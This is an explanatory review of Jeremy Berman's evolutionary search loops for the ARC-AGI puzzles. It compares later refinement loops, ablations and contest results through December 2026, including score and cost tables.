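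Settling the question would require running the same loop with the same model and budget, once in English and once in Python. Berman's post has no such comparison. He also wrote a paper, *From Parrots to Von Neumanns*, which won one of the $2,500 runner-up prizes in the 2025 contest, as did Pang's. *ARC Prize 2025*, the contest report (Chollet, Knoop and colleagues, 2026), treats the two systems as the same kind of loop in different languages and cites no controlled comparison from either paper. Even a list of the puzzles each system solved would help, because it would show whether English instructions solved a kind of puzzle that Python programs missed. A reader commenting on the post asked Berman for his list.

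### Berman's revised view of reasoning

Berman's first system had been his first AI research project. By September 2025 he was a research scientist at the start-up Reflection AI and had spent months training large models with reinforcement learning. In this method, a model attempts many problems, and training strengthens whatever led to correct answers. The experience changed his mind about what language models can learn.

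In 2024 Berman had argued that models trained to predict the next word can only imitate deduction. He now thought that reinforcement learning on chains of reasoning had been the obvious next step. It rewards a model for being right rather than sounding plausible, which pushes it towards logical consistency. He no longer suggested that AGI might need a new kind of model.

But Berman still thought something was badly wrong with how models reason. He had collected more than 100,000 records of reasoning models producing obviously false instructions for ARC-AGI puzzles. A model might think for 20 minutes, declare that an object was symmetrical when it plainly wasn't, and fail to see the mistake when corrected. Berman attributed such failures to "dead reasoning zones", areas of a model's weights where logic doesn't work. He argued that people carry their reasoning into subjects they don't know,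 so a logical economist who learns to program becomes a logical programmer.

His explanation was that models learn reasoning together with subject matter. Training on mathematics produces mathematical reasoning, training on code produces coding reasoning, and each transfers only partly to the other. ARC Prize (2025) similarly concluded in its review of the year that the reasoning of current AI systems is tied to what they know. Berman proposed training the general skill itself until a model applies the same logic everywhere. In the podcast interview, he called reasoning the "meta-skill" of creating new skills and compared the knowledge that models get from pre-training to a web of associations. He wanted training to produce a tree instead, in which each piece of knowledge follows from more basic ones. He and Machine Learning Street Talk also discussed an obstacle to this, which is that models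 tend to lose old abilities when they learn new ones.

The false claims about symmetry are weaker evidence for this than they seem. A person can see whether a shape is symmetrical, but a model that receives the grid as text has to work it out from rows of numbers. If it misreads the grid, it can reason correctly from that misreading and still produce a false instruction. Greenblatt had noticed that GPT-4o misread larger grids, and some of Berman's examples may have the same cause. One could test this by giving a model a correct description of the grid in words and checking whether its logic still fails.

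Berman also overstates how consistent people are. In the Wason selection task, a psychology experiment, most people choose the wrong cards when testing an abstract if-then rule, but do much better when a rule of the same form is about the legal drinking age. That looks a lot like reasoning fused with subject matter. People don't solve every ARC-AGI-2 puzzle either. The average test-taker got 60%, according to *The ARC of Progress towards AGI*. People and models may therefore differ in degree, though the gap was still large in 2025, when Grok 4 scored 16%.

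His remedy brings back the verifier problem from his 2024 post, because reinforcement learning can reward correct reasoning mainly in subjects where a computer can check the answer, such as arithmetic or code with tests. If reasoning stays tied to the subject in which it was learned, such training would improve models in those subjects without giving them the general skill. Berman's plan works only if training on enough different subjects produces reasoning that carries over to the rest, and he reports no experiment on that in the post.

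Berman was nonetheless fairly optimistic. In the later interview with Roko's Basilisk, after he had joined the start-up humans&, he thought systems much closer to AGI could plausibly appear within five to ten years. He expected much of the progress to come from models that learn from their own reasoning.

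## Later evidence, to December 2026, on what the search adds

Berman's search added about 13 points to Grok 4's scores in September 2025. Over the next 15 months, several groups built similar search loops around newer models, and a few tested which parts of a loop matter. The models themselves improved even faster, and by February 2026 the best of them scored far above Berman's ARC-AGI-2 record without a search loop.

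### Loops around stronger models

In its review of 2025, ARC Prize named refinement loops the year's central theme and gave Berman's and Pang's systems as its first examples. A refinement loop repeatedly changes a candidate solution in response to feedback, which in these two systems is the fitness score.

Poetiq, an AI start-up, had the highest verified score for a loop at that point. Its system has a model write and revise Python programs, and chooses its answers by consensus. With Gemini 3 Pro it scored 54% on ARC-AGI-2, compared with 31% for the model alone. The gain was bigger than Berman's, but the cost rose from $0.81 to about $31 a puzzle. Later in December Poetiq used OpenAI's GPT-5.2 and got 75% for under $8 a puzzle, according to The Decoder's *The ARC benchmark's fall marks another casualty of relentless AI optimization* (2025). That score is for the public puzzles and followed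 changes to the prompts and code, so it doesn't show how much the new model contributed.

In February 2026, Google's Gemini 3 Deep Think scored 84.6% at $13.62 a puzzle without any outside loop. It reasons at great length, using 138,000 tokens on one puzzle that Gemini 3 Pro solved with 96. ARC Prize regards such reasoning as itself a refinement loop, since the model proposes ideas, checks them and tries again. A base model's score may therefore already reflect a good deal of search.

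The AI company Imbue published the most useful comparison that month, because it ran the same loop around three models of very different strength. Each search starts from a program that returns the input grid unchanged. In each of up to 16 rounds, the system picks parents at random, favoring fitter programs, and the model revises them. A quarter of the time, the system gives the model three parents to combine, much as in Berman's pooling. The system sometimes prompts the model for a small change and sometimes for a complete rethink.

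Imbue also dealt with a weakness in Berman's fitness score, which can't rank programs that all fit the example pairs. In one ARC-AGI-2 puzzle, every example has a red dividing line with a pattern to its left. One test input has a yellow line, and another has a green line with the pattern on its right. A program that looks for red fits every example but fails the test. Imbue therefore bases 90% of the fitness score on the example pairs, 7% on a model's rating of how well the program suits the test inputs, and 3% on the simplicity of the code. Berman had doubted in 2024 that a model could be a good enough verifier, but here the model mainly has to rank programs that already fit the examples.

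The table shows what each loop added on ARC-AGI-2. "Misses recovered" is the gain divided by the share of puzzles that the model failed without the loop.

| Base model | Loop | Puzzles | Model alone | With loop | Misses recovered | Cost per puzzle |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Kimi K2.5 | Imbue | Public | 12.1% | 34.0% | 25% | $2.67 |
| Grok 4 | Berman | Semi-private | 16.0% | 29.4% | 16% | $30.40 |
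| Gemini 3 Pro | Poetiq | Semi-private | 31% | 54% | 33% | $31 |
| Gemini 3 Flash | Imbue | Public | 34.0% | 61.4% | 42% | $2.42 |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | Imbue | Public | 88.1% | 95.1% | 59% | $8.71 |

Imbue's gain fell from 27 points with Gemini 3 Flash to seven with Gemini 3.1 Pro, mainly because the stronger model left only 12% of the puzzles unsolved. The loop solved a larger share of those puzzles than of the ones Flash left unsolved.

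The likely reason is that a search works best on puzzles the model nearly solves. If each guess has a 5% chance of being right, 30 independent guesses will include a right one 79% of the time. If the chance is one in 10,000, that falls to 0.3%. As base models improve, some puzzles that were out of reach become close enough for a search to solve, while others are solved at the first attempt, leaving the search nothing to add. The gain in points therefore grows at first and then shrinks. Berman's results fit this pattern, since the same loop recovered 39% of Grok 4's misses on ARC-AGI-1 but only 16% on the harder ARC-AGI-2.

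These figures may overstate what the loops contribute, because they compare each loop with a much cheaper run of the model. Gemini 3.1 Pro missed only about 14 of the 120 public puzzles, and it might have solved several of them on another independent try. Imbue does not report a run with the same budget that used independent attempts and a vote. Longer reasoning alone can also add a lot. *Rules, Traces and Routing Statistics* (Nguyen and Trinh, 2026) reports that Qwen3.8-27B, a Chinese open-weight model, scores 22.8% on the semi-private puzzles at its low reasoning setting and 42.4% at its highest, for $0.45 a puzzle.

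Imbue also tried evolving English instructions alone, as Berman had. It reported no significant gain in accuracy and a large increase in cost, but gave no figures. This is the closest anyone has come to comparing English with Python, and it is further evidence that English wasn't decisive.

### Revising a guess or making a new one

Moghe and Chin's ARC-AGI-1 experiments with DeepSeek V3.2 show in more detail what revision adds. In their main system, five copies of the model study a puzzle, and five more each read all the findings and write a program. A program that solves at least half but not all of the example pairs gets one revision.

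| Version | Score | Cost per puzzle |
|---|---|---|
| Answer grid only, one attempt | 15.5% | $0.002 |
| Reasoning, then answer grid, one attempt | 30.0% | $0.004 |
| Main system | 57.5% | $0.25 |
| Main system without revision | 56.75% | up to $0.25 |
| Main system without a scratchpad for the program writers | 51.75% | $0.17 |
| With fresh exploration after failure | 67.25% | $0.62 |

The scratchpad had a much larger effect than revision. The 95% confidence interval for the effect of removing revision runs from a loss of 2 points to a gain of 0.25 points.

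For most puzzles, either most of the five programs were right or none were. When at least one was right, the system nearly always submitted it, so better selection could have helped very little. Moghe and Chin concluded that the system needed better ideas about the rule. In their next version, a copy whose program fails can request two new studies of the puzzle, up to three times, and list the ideas that have already failed in the request. This version solved 45 puzzles that the main system had missed, but failed on six that the main system had solved.

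In 31 of those 45 puzzles, the successful copy had requested a new study. The new version also allows many more revisions, so the new studies may not fully explain the successes. One puzzle shows how a new study can help. An arithmetic rule and a geometric rule both fit the example pairs, but only the geometric one gives the right test grid. All five copies in the main system used the arithmetic rule, as did four of the five in the new version. The fifth requested a new study and found the geometric rule.

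Given Berman's revision prompts, the model may try to repair a program even when the idea behind it is wrong. Moghe and Chin's results suggest that he might have gained more by using errors to prompt new ideas. He had proposed something similar in 2024: starting over when all lines of descent had stopped improving. If revision adds little, that would also help explain why his four-generation Deep version beat Shallow by only three puzzles out of 60.

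This isn't a direct test of Berman's loop. Moghe and Chin's main system made at most five revisions per puzzle, while Berman's 2024 system made up to 200 over three rounds. Its first drafts were also better informed, since each followed five separate studies of the puzzle. Greenblatt did gain 13 points from a single round of revision, perhaps because GPT-4o made so many off-by-one errors. If DeepSeek V3.2 makes fewer such errors, revision would have fewer to correct.

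A similar doubt about repeated revision applies to a very different system, the Tiny Recursive Model, which won the top paper prize in the 2025 contest. This network has only seven million parameters and improves its predicted grid in up to 16 steps. It scored 45% on ARC-AGI-1 and 8% on ARC-AGI-2. Moghe and Chin cite a later analysis by Roye-Azar and colleagues, in which a single step reached about 94% of the final accuracy.

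### Separating the search from the model

Giving the language model less to do can show what a search contributes. In *Combining LLMs and Genetic Search for ARC-AGI-2* (2026), Dyachenko has a model write only the first programs, in a small purpose-built language. An ordinary genetic algorithm then evolves them, running 8,000 programs per generation. On 60 public ARC-AGI-2 puzzles, the model's programs solved two and the search solved four more, according to *Ceci n'est pas une pipe*. When the search started from random programs, it never found one that fit all the example pairs, though Dyachenko changed the set-up during that test. Six puzzles are very few, but the results suggest that neither the model nor the search would have achieved much alone.

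Case and Danger's *Understanding is Compression, Problem-Solving is Search, Intuition is Pattern-Matching* (2026) describes AlexNot, an evolutionary search that uses no neural networks. It scored 13.33% on the public ARC-AGI-2 puzzles at a tiny fraction of a cent per puzzle, not far below Grok 4's 16% on the semi-private set. But AlexNot added little to a good neural system. Combined with NVARC, the winner of the 2025 offline contest, it scored 31.53%. Nguyen and Trinh averaged 28.96% with NVARC's released model alone, with a standard deviation of about two points across repeated runs.

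SOAR, a 2025 system by Pourcel, Colas and Oudeyer, makes it harder to separate the search's contribution from the model's, because it trains the model on its own search attempts. In the first phase, a model writes and revises programs, as in Berman's 2024 system. In the second, SOAR turns those attempts into training problems. A program that fails its puzzle still correctly solves a different puzzle, one whose correct outputs are those the program produced. Training on these problems makes the model better at writing and revising programs, and the two phases then repeat.

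SOAR solved 52% of the public ARC-AGI-1 puzzles with open models. In 2024, Berman thought that training Claude on 10,000 correct solutions might solve ARC-AGI-1. SOAR doesn't need anyone to collect such solutions, but it didn't come close to solving the test. Berman had scored 58.5% on the public set using Claude without that training.

### Generalization and ARC data in training

ARC-AGI-2 is harder than ARC-AGI-1 for people too, so the drop in Berman's score between them doesn't prove that his system depended on familiarity with the older puzzles. The much higher scores of 2026 may partly reflect models' familiarity with this kind of puzzle, so they don't prove that models now adapt well to new problems in general.

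ARC Prize believes that this has happened to some extent. While verifying Gemini 3, it noticed that the model's reasoning matched the number 3 to green and 6 to magenta. ARC-AGI uses those colours, but the prompt contained only grids of numbers and mentioned neither ARC nor its colours. ARC Prize concluded that ARC data was well represented in the model. Keeping the test puzzles secret gives less protection if they closely resemble public puzzles that the model was trained on.

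The colours show that Gemini recognised the format, but not that it had seen the hidden puzzles. ARC Prize said it didn't know how much the familiarity helped and couldn't tell whether it was deliberate.

Nguyen and Trinh's experiments give a rough measure, for one small model, of how much practice on real public puzzles helps with the hidden ones. They trained NVARC further on 1,920 records of real ARC puzzles, and its average on the semi-private set rose from 28.96% to 31.72%. Training on almost 96,000 synthetic puzzles, which they built from 12,000 distinct rules, brought no further improvement. Practice on real puzzles therefore does seem to help, though the gain was under three points. NVARC's developers had already trained it on more than three million similar examples, so it had less left to learn from the real puzzles.

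Familiarity with the puzzles is a bigger problem for judging a model's reasoning from a high score than for estimating what a search adds, because the model has that familiarity with or without the search. Even on familiar puzzles, a model can produce the correct grid with a poor grasp of the rule. *PotARCin* reports that Claude 4.6 Opus, at a low reasoning setting, got the right grid for 87.6% of the public ARC-AGI-1 training puzzles but passed the full set of related tests, such as defining the rule and inverting it, for only 37.6%.

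### The 2026 contest and ARC-AGI-3

ARC Prize announced its 2026 results on December 4. *ARC Prize 2026* (Faisal, 2026) reports that four teams scored above 85% on the private ARC-AGI-2 puzzles. Yi-Chia Chen, competing as Fields Model, came first with 91.25%, up from the previous year's winning score of 24.03%. The systems had to run offline on four Nvidia L4 chips for at most 12 hours. The 2025 winner had the same limit, so the improvement didn't come from more test-time compute.

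It is unclear whether the four systems use program search. Faisal doesn't describe how they work, though the winning code is public. He reports that a model with only 76 million parameters, trained from scratch, scored 35.69% on the contest's public leaderboard. That is above the 29.4% that Berman's search reached with Grok 4.

Nguyen and Trinh's entries in the same contest used programs mainly as a check. Qwen3.8-27B reasoned at length about each puzzle and gave an answer, then wrote a Python program that the system ran on the example pairs. A program that fit the pairs could supply the second attempt. Nguyen and Trinh also trained the model on its own correct solutions, but most of the improvement from 26.81% to 44.03% came from the way they ran it. Without that training, the model gets 42.4% with no time limit, close to the final score, so much of the benefit probably came from fitting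 enough reasoning into 12 hours. A larger model with a tool for checking programs reached 56.67%.

ARC-AGI-3, released in March 2026, consists of small video games whose rules and goals the player has to discover. At its launch, The Decoder reported that every leading model scored below 1%. By December, OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra scored 70.3% with ARC Prize's standard software and 100% with an adapter that lets the model keep its reasoning from one move to the next. The standard software carries forward only the notes a model chooses to keep, as ARC Prize's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3* (2026) explains. Google's Gemini 4 Argon had a larger gap, with scores of 49.8% and 97.5%. Claude Fable 5.2 had the best score with the standard software, 81.2%.

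OpenAI had found a similar effect in July. Its *How enabling two settings tripled our scores on the ARC-AGI-3 benchmark* (2026) reports that GPT-5.6 scored higher when it could keep its earlier reasoning and condense a long history.

These gaps show that the software around a model can matter a great deal, but they don't measure search in Berman's sense. The adapter preserves the model's earlier reasoning without generating or scoring rival candidates, so the 30-point difference for GPT-6.2 Astra mostly reflects how much worse the model does when it loses that reasoning. ARC-AGI-3 also provides no example pairs on which to test a rule in advance, so a player can get feedback only by making moves.
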